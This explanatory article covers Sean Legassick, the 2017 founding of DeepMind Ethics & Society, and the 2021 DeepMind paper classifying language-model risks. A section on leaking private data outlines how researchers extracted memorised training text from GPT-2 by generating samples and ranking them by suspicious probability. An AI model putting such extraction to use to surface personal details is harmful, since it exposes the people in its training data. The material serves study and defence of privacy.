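# Sean Legassick and DeepMind Ethics &amp; Society's Early Approach to AI Ethics

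## Sean Legassick's career and public appearances

Sean Legassick is a software engineer and technology policy specialist who led DeepMind Ethics & Society with Verity Harding. The AI company DeepMind launched this research unit in October 2017 to study the effects of AI on society, and Legassick and Harding wrote the announcement, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017). He also co-wrote "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (December 2021) with 22 others. The paper deals with systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. His place in the history of AI ethics rests mostly on these two joint works, and there is little on record that he wrote or said alone.

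Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), he thought that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, was achievable and that its makers should build it safely and deliberately. Google bought the company in 2014, and it has been called Google DeepMind since 2023.

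Around 2017, people who thought about the risks of AI tended to fall into two camps, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety aims to make AI systems, including very capable future ones, behave reliably and as intended. AI ethics studies how AI affects people and society and what its makers owe them. A facial recognition system might work exactly as its engineers intended, and so pose no safety problem in this sense, but still raise an ethical problem if the police use it to follow protesters. TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, a summary of a Guardian profile of the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguishes the camps mainly by time, with the safety camp worried about a future superintelligence going rogue and the ethics camp about present harms such as biased facial recognition.

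DeepMind's undated page about its principles, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, has separate headings for "Technical safety" and "Ethics & Society", but the safety teams are responsible for present systems as well as future ones. The company's division was closer to one between engineering problems and questions about AI's wider impact than one between present and future systems. Gabriel, who joined DeepMind in 2017, tried to connect engineering with these wider questions in a 2020 paper. He argued that it is hard to get a machine to follow a set of values, and harder still to choose the values when people disagree deeply about them.

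Legassick worked on AI ethics, but the fullest account of his career comes from a conference on advanced AI attended by many safety researchers, Beneficial AGI, held in Puerto Rico in January 2019. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies, organised it. According to the short biography in the institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), Legassick took his first degree, in artificial intelligence, at Sussex University and then a master's in sociology at Goldsmiths, University of London. He had more than 20 years of industry experience, including as a lead developer at Demon Internet, an early British internet provider. He had also contributed to the open-source projects of the Apache and Django foundations, which publish software, much of it for running and building websites.

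By January 2019, Legassick had spent three years at DeepMind researching the social, economic, ethical, legal and philosophical implications of AI. He probably began this work around the start of 2016, well over a year before the company announced its Ethics & Society unit.

Press coverage of the launch gave less detail about Legassick. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) introduced Harding as the former head of public policy for Google's European business and Legassick only as a "technology consultant". The label may describe his work before DeepMind, in which case it does not contradict the biography. But it leaves out his sociology degree and research, and a reader could easily have taken him for an outsider hired to front a new team. The biography is the better guide, though conference biographies tend to come from the participants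 themselves, and its phrase "notable contributions", used of his open-source work, is typical of them.

Some of that open-source work is also recorded elsewhere. Apache Commons' *Project Team* page for FileUpload, a component that lets web applications receive files from users, lists a Sean Legassick as a contributor, meaning someone who sent in patches, suggestions or documentation but could not change the code directly. The same name and email address appear in the source code of Apache Turbine, a framework for building web applications in Java. He is one of more than a dozen people credited with writing its central component, including Stevens and McLaughlin. This is very likely the same man, since the name is uncommon and the biography mentions Apache, though neither page mentions DeepMind. The lists of names don't show how much of the code he wrote. The biography is the only evidence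 of his involvement with Demon Internet and Django.

The 2019 Puerto Rico conference is also his only documented public appearance from this period. He attended with at least two colleagues from the ethics side of DeepMind. Sasha Brown worked with the company's engineering teams to put ethics into practice, and Marie-Therese Png, a doctoral candidate at Oxford and an intern at the unit, studied intercultural AI ethics and global justice. Several of DeepMind's safety researchers also took part, including Victoria Krakovna, who worked on specifying objectives for AI systems, and Jan Leike, who worked on making AI agents act as their designers intended.

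Harding spoke for the unit on at least one other occasion. She, but not Legassick, is one of the four people interviewed in *AI for everyone*, a DeepMind podcast episode about the ethics of AI. No programme, recording, transcript or set of attendee's notes has been found for a public talk by him between 2016 and 2022 on DeepMind's approach to ethics and safety. He may have given such talks, but the Puerto Rico document lists participants, not speakers, and does not indicate what he said there.

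## The founding of DeepMind Ethics & Society in 2017

On 3 October 2017, Legassick and Verity Harding signed a short announcement on DeepMind's website. It is the closest thing on record to a statement of his views, but it uses "we" to mean the company, so an outsider cannot tell which sentences he wrote.

### The argument for the unit

Legassick and Harding started from the claim that technology is not value neutral. If a design already favours some people over others, its designers share the blame for a bad use, whereas those who consider technology neutral blame only the user. Legassick and Harding therefore wrote that technologists "must take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of their work".

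They credited a study that illustrates the opening claim, Julia Angwin's work on racism in criminal justice algorithms, but did not argue for the claim themselves. Angwin's team at the news organisation ProPublica examined software that a county court in Florida used to predict reoffending. The software was particularly likely to flag black defendants falsely as future criminals, according to the RSA, a British charity that later worked with DeepMind. An algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it. It need not use race, Science Trends explained in its report on the launch, because the quality of local housing or schools can stand in for it.

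Legassick and Harding argued that innovation does not guarantee social progress, so people who want good outcomes from AI must fight for them and build them in from the beginning. Their premise was that "all AI applications should remain under meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. They wrote that working out what this means in practice takes rigorous research, which engineers cannot do by themselves. They wanted humanities scholars, social scientists and civil society groups to take part, and they wanted society's priorities to shape the technology.

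From this they drew the unit's two aims, which were to help technologists apply ethics in their own work and to help society foresee and steer the effects of AI.

The argument is weakest where it moves from responsibility to research. A company that accepts responsibility for its products might well study their effects, but it might also give someone the authority to hold a product back, or say in advance which findings would make it do so. Legassick and Harding committed DeepMind only to conducting and funding research, taking advice from outside advisers called Fellows, and welcoming feedback. They gave the unit no power to stop or change a project, and nobody at DeepMind had to act on its advice or even reply to it.

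Legassick and Harding also did not define meaningful human control. Without a definition, a company could count a nurse as being in control even if he or she approved every computer-generated alert for lack of time to check them. Legassick and Harding said they were not on "a quest for closed solutions", and a company that settled the meaning alone would have cut short the discussion it was asking for. That is a fair reason to leave the term undefined, but it does not explain who inside DeepMind was to decide in the meantime.

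### Staff, Fellows and principles

At launch, the unit had eight full-time researchers and nine partnerships with research institutions, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. DeepMind planned to expand the unit to 25 full-time staff within a year. Science Trends put the starting staff at six, but most other reports give eight.

AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* reported that DeepMind had been developing the team for 18 months, or since about April 2016. This fits Legassick's biography, according to which he began his own research on the subject a few months earlier. Harding came from public policy at Google and Legassick from software and sociology, so the leadership already had some of the mix of disciplines the announcement called for.

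The unit had six Fellows, and Futurism's *A World Leader in AI Just Established an Ethics Committee* described them as unpaid. DeepMind's review of its year, *2017* (2017), names five: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the climate change specialist Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika, who chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm. Gizmodo Australia named the sixth, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, was the Fellow most closely associated with the dangers of very capable future AI, and he appears in the Future of Life Institute's list for the 2019 conference that Legassick attended. None of the six was known mainly for work on algorithmic discrimination, the subject of the first study that Legassick and Harding cited.

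DeepMind did not pay the Fellows, so they had no fee to lose by criticising it. But their brief was narrow. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* quotes DeepMind as wanting their help with "oversight, critical feedback and guidance for our research strategy and work program". Read literally, this gave them oversight of the unit's research but not of the products DeepMind was building.

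Legassick and Harding said that the Fellows, other academics and civil society had helped to write the unit's principles. There were five, and Science Trends gave the fullest account of them. The dangers behind them are fairly easy to infer:

- **Social benefit.** AI should serve the global social and environmental good. This guarded against treating commercial or technical success as good enough.
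- **Rigorous and evidence-based.** The unit would open its research to peer review and criticism, which guarded against speculation and against publicity presented as research.
- **Transparent and open.** The unit would disclose its partners and projects, give grants without restrictions and make no attempt to influence results. Researchers who worked with it would disclose its funding. The danger was that DeepMind might buy favourable findings, or look as if it had.
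- **Diverse and interdisciplinary.** Many disciplines and viewpoints would take part, so that engineers did not decide alone what counted as a problem.
- **Collaborative and inclusive.** The unit would support public as well as academic discussion, so that experts did not settle the matter among themselves.

DeepMind also published a list of key ethical challenges, which included the economic impact of AI, the management of AI risk, and AI morality and values, according to Gizmodo Australia. IBTimes UK also mentioned governance and accountability, and Quartz reported that the unit would explore algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons. The list covered both AI ethics and AI safety, which are usually treated separately. Human control also spanned the two fields. In its review of 2017, DeepMind described keeping future systems under meaningful human control as work for its technical safety team.

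### The dispute over NHS patient data

SiliconANGLE's headline about the launch began "Following health data controversy". In September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service trust that runs a London hospital, had signed an agreement that let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records identified people who had come to the hospital in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that checks test results for signs of acute kidney injury and alerts clinicians on their phones. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit* recounts that the trust shared the records without the patients' knowledge or consent and gave them no chance to opt out.

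In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free trust had failed to comply with it. The ruling was against the trust rather than DeepMind, which had acted as a "data processor" on the trust's instructions. The Commissioner raised no issue about the security of the data.

DeepMind still accepted part of the blame. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dominic King, who worked on its health projects, wrote in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* (2017) that the company had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules on patient data. They said they had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians, when DeepMind should also have answered to patients and the public. "We got that wrong," they wrote. By then DeepMind and the Royal Free had replaced their first contract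 with a more detailed one, and DeepMind had begun to publish its contracts with other trusts. It had also invited nine Independent Reviewers to scrutinise its health work.

Their admission resembles the argument Legassick and Harding made three months later. DeepMind had built a tool and asked afterwards who else should have had a say in it. Preparations for the unit began more than a year before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted it. *New Scientist* had exposed the data sharing in 2016, the year those preparations started, but it is unclear from the dates whether the exposure played a part.

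The campaign group medConfidential thought DeepMind had still not been candid with the public. In the month of the launch, two of its members, Smith and Booth (2017), wrote to the Partnership on AI, an industry and charity body that DeepMind had helped to found. They complained that DeepMind would not say whether it had fed the patient data to its AI. DeepMind had said in one published answer that it had applied no AI to "that dataset", but they found it unclear which dataset this meant. In its press release *Google DeepMind unlawfully copied the medical records of 1.6 million NHS patients*, medConfidential went well beyond the Commissioner's finding and accused the company of breaking the law and lying about it.

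### The ethics board and the question of independence

Google had already promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) reported that the board had convened in early 2016, but Gizmodo Australia quoted *The Guardian* as doubting whether it had officially met. The members' names were secret, and Silicon Republic reported that TechCrunch journalist Natasha Lomas wanted DeepMind to publish them or explain why it would not. Suleyman told *Wired UK* that the board was concerned with artificial general intelligence, a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook.

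DeepMind now had a panel for its health work, an anonymous board for the still-distant prospect of artificial general intelligence, and a research unit for the effects of AI on society. Quartz saw no indication that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. This was perhaps too strong, since the unit meant to help technologists, presumably including DeepMind's. Even so, the public knew of no reviewer for DeepMind products unrelated to health or general intelligence.

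The Nuffield Council, a British body that advises on ethical questions in biology and medicine, raised a broader objection within days of the launch. It expected useful research from the unit, but thought a group inside a Google company could not have the independence that public confidence requires. Gizmodo Australia asked whether Google would listen if the unit advised against a profitable use of AI. Science Trends reported that Suleyman expected people to ask whether DeepMind was "just in-housing" ethics. He said he shared the critics' concerns and might find in a year that some things were wrong, but this admission did not give the unit any more power.

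The founding announcement gave the unit no power to block DeepMind's decisions, which mattered in late 2018, when DeepMind's founders announced that Google would take control of Streams. DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent company, and MIT Technology Review thought DeepMind seemed to be weakening that commitment.

### What the unit funded and convened

DeepMind planned to start publishing research in 2018. Some of its staff did, including Iason Gabriel with his 2020 paper on values, but the work that DeepMind paid for or hosted elsewhere is easier to connect with the Ethics & Society unit.

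Much of it was public discussion. The day after the launch, the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, announced a lecture series with DeepMind that ran through 2018. Such discussion was needed, since only one in ten of the British public recognised the term "machine learning", according to the Royal Society's *You and AI*.

The RSA went further and planned a series of citizens' juries on AI in criminal justice and in democratic debate. In these juries, members of the public question experts and weigh the arguments. The RSA's later report describes one jury, on AI in decision-making, and includes a toolkit for organisations that want to run their own ethical processes. When a reader asked how independent the project was, the RSA replied that it ran the work itself and would set up an advisory board separate from DeepMind and Google.

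In September 2018 the public participation charity Involve prepared three roundtables with DeepMind on automated decisions in public services. *Exploring the multiple debates about AI and ethics*, a briefing paper for the first roundtable, was meant to map the views of academics, business leaders, ethicists and others without pressing them to agree. The organisers hoped to end with a shared idea of how public debate could better shape the use of AI.

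These projects served the unit's second aim, helping society to direct AI. The RSA and Involve chose serious subjects (courts, elections and public services), but neither project asked the public to judge a system DeepMind was building.

DeepMind's grant to the Oxford Internet Institute tested the principle of openness. The grant funded a project on explainable and accountable algorithms, which the researcher Sandra Wachter led from January 2018. For *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, Williams (2019) asked the institute for papers that acknowledged money from Google or DeepMind. It provided four, all written or published in or after April 2019. Williams also found two papers on algorithmic accountability by Wachter and her colleague Brent Mittelstadt, published since January 2018, that did not acknowledge DeepMind's funding.

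The institute answered that it listed its corporate supporters on its website. It added that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently acknowledged the funding in papers that criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. Nothing in Williams's account suggests that the grant made the findings more favourable. It was the researchers who left out the acknowledgement, but the unit had said its collaborators would make this kind of disclosure.

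DeepMind described its support for Oxford as "unrestricted donations", although its website named the subject the money would support. A funder can affect which questions people study without changing the findings. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor whom Williams quoted, objected that a university abdicates its role when it takes a firm's money to study the ethics of that firm's core business.

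DeepMind accepted one firm limit in these years by signing public pledges against the use of its technology for lethal autonomous weapons. This was a more definite commitment than anything in the 2017 announcement. DeepMind signed the pledges as a company, and the unit's role in the decision is unclear.

### From the unit to the present councils

DeepMind does not seem to have said whether the unit ever reached 25 people, or when its leaders left. Legassick was still at the company in January 2019. That September, DeepMind (2019) still referred podcast listeners to the unit for further reading. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), a directory, marks the project as "put to rest" and links to an August 2019 copy of its page. The directory also gets the founding year wrong, so it is poor evidence for when the unit ended.

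DeepMind's description of the unit had changed by then or soon after. In 2017 the unit's purpose was to "explore and understand the real-world impacts of AI". *Safety and Ethics*, an undated DeepMind page about the company's principles, says that DeepMind created the unit "to guide the responsible development and deployment of AI", with ethicists and policy researchers working closely with the AI research team. This second role is more practical and closer to DeepMind's own projects.

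Two undated DeepMind job advertisements suggest that the work later split into advice and research. *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society* sought someone to analyse the risks and benefits of life sciences projects and make recommendations, mainly to DeepMind's own teams, so the advisory work had kept the old name. *Ethics Research Scientist* described a post whose main duties included peer-reviewed research.

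Review of the company's research also became more formal. In a May 2022 post for DeepMind, Lila Ibrahim (2022), the company's chief operating officer, described a multidisciplinary leadership group that advised on the risks and social impact of research. She wrote that formalising the group had been one of her first initiatives at the company. Four months later, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of ethical evaluation in practice. Sasha Brown, who had gone to Puerto Rico with Legassick in 2019, was one of the co-authors.

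As of 2025 the company has two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks work against Google's AI principles and, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, spends its time "advising and partnering with research and product teams". The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very powerful future systems. This division resembles the one in 2017 between the unit and the ethics board, but the company now says publicly who leads the AGI group. The Responsibility and Safety Council also works directly with product teams, which the 2017 announcement never promised the unit would do, although advising and partnering do not include the power to stop a project.

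## How "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" works

A language model, the kind of text-predicting system that the 2021 paper is about, handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "cheese" a very low one. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage:

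p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Here w₁ to w_T are the tokens in order, and p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the training text becomes more probable. To generate text, a program picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

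Many of the risks in the 2021 paper come from this procedure. Training rewards a model for matching its training text, even if that text is unfair, private or false. Training on true text doesn't guarantee true output either. In the paper's example, a model that has read "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", though nobody has said so and it may be false.

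### How the authors made the list

Work on "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models", which lists the dangers of language models, began in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021. DeepMind released the paper that December, on the same day as two others, according to its *Language modelling at scale*. One was a detailed study of Gopher, DeepMind's own language model with 280 billion parameters, and the other described RETRO, a model that looks up passages in a large collection of text as it writes.

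"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" aims to support responsible innovation, which means assessing a technology's possible harms and benefits during its development. It also aims to inform public debate and to break a large subject into risks small enough to work on. Other researchers had already described many of these risks, and the paper's main contribution was to put them into one classification.

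"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" is a review with no new experiments. It draws on computer science, linguistics, the social sciences, civil society reports, news and its authors' own expertise. The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. For stereotypes, the paper cites tests of particular models, including one in which OpenAI's GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. For job quality, the argument is based on how industrial robots had affected factory and warehouse work.

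Legassick is 21st of the 23 authors. Laura Weidinger is first and the philosopher Iason Gabriel is last. Legassick's colleague Sasha Brown is also an author. Neither the paper nor its peer-reviewed successor of June 2022, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, has a statement of who contributed what. In computer science the first author has usually done the most work and the last has often supervised it, but readers can infer very little about Legassick's contribution from 21st place.

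Two passages in the paper resemble the announcement that Legassick and Harding wrote in 2017. One says that language models are never "value neutral", and the other cites the ProPublica investigation of software for predicting reoffending. Both ideas were common in AI ethics by 2021, and the paper credits the first to other scholars, so neither passage is evidence of what Legassick wrote in the paper.

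### The six areas and 21 risks

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" sorts the risks into six areas, mostly by how the harm comes about. It labels each risk as observed (O) or anticipated (A).

| Risk area | Mechanism | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects unjust or abusive language in its training text | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination (O); exclusionary norms (O); toxic language (O); lower performance for some languages and social groups (O) |
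| Information hazards | The model produces private or dangerous information that is in the training text or can be inferred from it | Leaking private information (O); correctly inferring private information (A); leaking or inferring other sensitive information (A) |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives high probability to false, misleading or poor information | Spreading false information (O); material harm, as in medicine or law (O); leading users to unethical or illegal acts (O) |
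| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm on purpose | Cheaper, more effective disinformation (A); fraud and targeted manipulation (A); code for cyberattacks or weapons (A); illegitimate surveillance and censorship (A) |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People talk with the model directly and may trust it too much | Overreliance on systems that seem human (A); exploiting trust to obtain private information (A); stereotypes in an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity (O) |
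| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental harm (O); inequality and worse jobs (A); undermining creative work (A); unequal access to benefits (O) |

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" classifies eleven risks as observed and ten as anticipated. It treats observed risks as well documented, so the next step was to reduce them and measure what level is acceptable. For anticipated risks, researchers still had to establish how likely they were and in what circumstances they would matter. The labels describe the state of the evidence in 2021, not the severity of the risks. All four malicious uses are anticipated, including help with cyberattacks, which could do far more damage than many observed risks.

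"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" applies the labels "observed" and "anticipated" slightly inconsistently. It classes stereotyped assistants as an observed risk based on voice assistants, while noting that most such products did not yet use language models. It classes disinformation as anticipated, although a student had already used GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that reached first place on the technology site Hacker News.

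"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" also traced the risks to their origins, which include the choice of training text, the way a model learns, the computing power it needs, and decisions about who may use it and for what. A single origin can produce several risks. Unfiltered web text, for example, can contain both insults and home addresses, so careful selection could reduce both harms. The paper cautioned, however, that the origin of a risk is not always the best place to address it, because a later fix may be easier. A company that cannot remove every sexist sentence from its training text can still avoid giving its assistant a woman's name and a submissive manner.

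### A worked example: leaking private data

Private data can enter the training text without any mistake by the person concerned, since someone else may post it or it may come from an earlier leak. People also publish their own details for a limited purpose. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who had put their name, address, email, and phone and fax numbers online as contact information for a software project. Although these details were not secret, a model that outputs them in an unrelated conversation takes them out of the setting in which the person chose to share them.

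The model learns such details because training rewards it for predicting the next token, and it predicts a passage best when it has memorised it exactly. Many researchers thought this would rarely happen with very large collections of text. They found that models predicted their training text, on average, only slightly better than new text, and a large gap would have suggested memorisation. Carlini and colleagues showed that this average was misleading, because a model can memorise a few passages while predicting most of its training text about as well as new text.

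Researchers tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. They had it generate a large amount of text, then looked for passages it assigned a suspiciously high probability, for example compared with a second model. Of the 1,800 candidates they selected, more than 600 were exact copies of training text, including some that appeared on only one web page. Larger versions of the model were more vulnerable.

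The one-third figure applies only to the GPT-2 passages that the researchers had picked as most suspicious. The 2021 paper gives a much lower estimate for ordinary samples, at least 0.1%. At that rate, a system with millions of users would still reproduce many memorised passages, even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do. The 2021 paper also describes Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

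Developers can act at three stages. Before training, they can curate the text by removing personal details and duplicates. This addresses the problem at its source, but nobody can reliably find every private fact in a large part of the web. Some facts are also private only in certain contexts, and a filter can recognise a phone number by its format more easily than it can determine whether a sentence about someone's illness should be public.

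During training, they can use differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Suppose a company trains a model twice, once with a certain email in the training text and once without it. Differential privacy guarantees that the two results will be hard to tell apart. Formally, for any two sets of training text D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of possible results S, a training method M must satisfy

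P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 2, the email can make a result at most about 7.4 times as probable as it would be without the email, apart from the small allowance δ. The usual method calculates how each example would change the model, reduces any change above a fixed size to that size, and adds random noise to the total. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of examples, but the noise tends to hide a detail from one email.

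The 2021 authors doubted that this was practical for text scraped from the web. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, have since trained a fairly small model, with one billion parameters, entirely under differential privacy, with ε at most 2. Borja Balle, one of the 2021 authors, was a technical lead. The team tested the model on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation. But it was only about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a test of trivia questions, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of similar size, scored 40%. The guarantee also applies to single stretches of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a phone number that appears on many pages.

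After training, a company can limit access to the model by keeping its parameters secret, choosing who may use it, and watching for people trying to extract data. Keeping the parameters secret is not enough, since Carlini and colleagues extracted data just by sending the model text and seeing the probabilities it returned. Limiting access doesn't remove the private data that curation and training failed to keep out, but it reduces the number of people who can get at it.

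Differential privacy does little about the second risk in this area, correctly inferring private information. A model might guess a user's religion from how they write, using patterns in other people's text, even if its training data contained nothing about that user. The loss of privacy may feel the same to the user. The paper separates the two risks because they need different remedies, and for inference it suggests preventing a model from making certain kinds of guesses.

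### How one fix can worsen another harm

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" warned against treating each risk separately, and its main example is toxic language. A developer may filter abusive text out of the training data or a model's answers. Such filters wrongly flag harmless text by or about marginalised groups more often than other text, and this happens especially often with African American English. If the filter removes this text from the training data, the model has less of it to learn from and is likely to handle it less well. Reducing toxic language can therefore increase another risk in the first area, lower performance for some social groups.

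A developer who measured only toxicity would count this as a success. A single list of risks is useful in practice because it gives the developer other things to check after each change. The list cannot determine how much loss in one area is acceptable for a gain in another, and "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" says that a wide range of people should help set such standards.

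Differential privacy is now an example that spans two risk areas. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen. They asked it to write articles on some of the same topics and checked its claims against Wikipedia. For topics in AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with moderate privacy (ε = 16) and 31.6% with stricter privacy (ε = 8). The drop with moderate privacy was too small to rule out chance, but the drop with stricter privacy was not. VaultGemma also made more false claims than ordinary Gemma models.

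When the private models had failed to learn something, they wrote something false rather than leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability more evenly across possible next tokens, which probably makes wrong ones more likely. A hospital that used differential privacy to protect its patients' records could therefore get a model that gives its doctors more false information.

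### Responsibility and exclusions

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" places much of the responsibility on the organisations that develop language models. Research can become a product quickly, which leaves outsiders little time to study it. Few people have the skill and computing power to train a large model, and few outside the main research groups can examine one directly. Often the same organisation trains the model and builds the products.

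This is a strong argument, but the companies helped create the situation it describes. Outsiders cannot test a model partly because its developer does not let them, and the authors recommended limiting access to prevent misuse. Such limits can also keep out independent researchers. The authors acknowledged that poor access had held back research on how people interact with powerful chatbots, but they did not work out how a company should balance preventing misuse with allowing research.

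"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" went further than the 2017 announcement in one respect, by stating that a model is not safe to use if its developers have not done enough about harmful language, and that adequate assurance may be impossible for some very high-stakes uses. But it did not define what counts as enough or name anyone at DeepMind who would decide.

The authors also set limits on what they covered:

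- **Benefits.** They expected language models to bring large benefits but left these to separate research. The paper therefore cannot show whether a particular model would do more good than harm.
- **Most harms from training.** They concentrated on models in use. Other researchers had already written about the working conditions of people who label data, the supply of hardware and the energy used in training.
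- **Multimodal systems.** These combine language with images, robotics or other kinds of data. The authors thought that several of their findings would carry over, but did not assess the additional risks.
- **Risks several years off, and superintelligence.** They concentrated on the models of the time and referred readers to other work on more capable future systems.

The last exclusion puts the paper mainly on the AI ethics side of the field. But the paper also cites safety research on deception by AI systems, and takes the term "information hazard" from Nick Bostrom, one of the unit's Fellows.

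### The 2022 conference version

The same 23 authors presented a shorter version at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Seoul in June 2022. It described their method more fully, which makes the list of risks easier to judge. They had held workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers to identify risks, including ones that had not yet appeared, and then searched the literature for gaps. They acknowledged that they would need more outside perspectives.

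They renamed two areas "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". They also combined some of the information hazards, made unethical advice part of the risk of material harm, and made manipulation by humanlike systems a separate risk. They still gave the total as 21, but the text has only 20 headings for individual risks.

The new version is also more practical. For each observed risk, it sets out the evidence and possible remedies, such as having a model cite web pages for its factual claims or giving an assistant several voices. Some of the evidence came from DeepMind's own model, Gopher. Its developers had found it "straightforward" to make Gopher produce toxic or harmful statements, and training it had caused emissions comparable to those of about 300 passengers' return flights between London and New York.

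In 2021, "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" cited a finding that larger models did worse at avoiding false claims. By 2022, its authors reported that larger models did better on factual questions overall but remained unreliable, particularly on common misconceptions. They still thought that increasing model size alone would not solve the problem of misinformation.

The label for disinformation also changed from "anticipated" to "observed", which corrected the previous year's odd classification. The label for unequal access to the benefits of language models changed from "observed" to "anticipated", without explanation.

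## How the paper's list of risks has held up since 2021

The labels "observed" and "anticipated" make the 2021 list fairly easy to check, because they show which harms its authors thought had already happened. Weidinger and colleagues finished the list in summer 2021, called it "a snapshot in time", and said it would need updates as new problems emerged. Researchers have since tried to measure some of the harms, a team at MIT has built a much larger version of the list, and several of the anticipated harms have occurred.

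### From listing harms to measuring them

Ten of the 23 authors, not including Legassick, soon moved on to measurement. With two other DeepMind researchers, they wrote *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022), a paper about benchmarks. A benchmark here is a set of texts to feed to a model, plus a rule for scoring its replies.

Rauh and colleagues wanted anyone who designs a benchmark to settle six questions. One is what the harm is, since people use words like "bias" and "toxicity" for different things. Another is whether a single output can do the harm, as a slur can. A model that writes sentences like "He was a doctor" much more often than "She was a doctor" may also do harm, but only a count over many outputs will reveal it. A third question is what context is needed to judge an output. "They should all be killed" sounds like a threat until the reader sees that the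 previous sentence is about experiments with a software bug. The designer also has to decide who suffers the harm (the person described, the reader, the apparent author or society at large) and which social groups to compare. The last question is whether the harm lies in how a model portrays people, in how well it works for them, or in what they end up with, such as a loan or a job.

They then applied these questions to 17 existing benchmarks. Sixteen measured how models portrayed people or how well they performed for different groups. None measured whether anyone had lost a loan, a job or a service. Only four tested for individual harmful outputs. The texts in the benchmarks tended to be short, although people often gave the newest models long texts.

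So "observed" in 2021 meant only that someone had seen a harm, even if no one could say how common it was or how badly it affected people. The benchmarks also concentrated on the first risk area, discrimination and toxicity. None of the 17 tested whether a model could help someone commit fraud or break into a computer, although the 2021 authors had asked for more evidence on both of these anticipated risks.

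### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024 there were dozens of lists of AI risks, and they often used one word for several problems. "Privacy" could refer to a model leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to merge the lists into one database, which they still update.

Their searches returned 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their decisions to predict which were relevant. They then read 91 papers in full and kept 43. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Recommendations from experts and the public added 31 documents. Since version 4, released in December 2025, the database has held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

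Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks by subject using the June 2022 version of DeepMind's list, which they revised where risks did not fit. They chose it because it and its related papers were among the most cited and its categories were among the most comprehensive. One team member tried to sort 100 risks into the categories, revised the categories with colleagues, tried another 100, and then sorted the remaining 577. The risks that most often did not fit were failures and safety problems of AI systems themselves, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers or weak governance.

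The finished scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Six of the domains descend from DeepMind's six risk areas, and the seventh is new.

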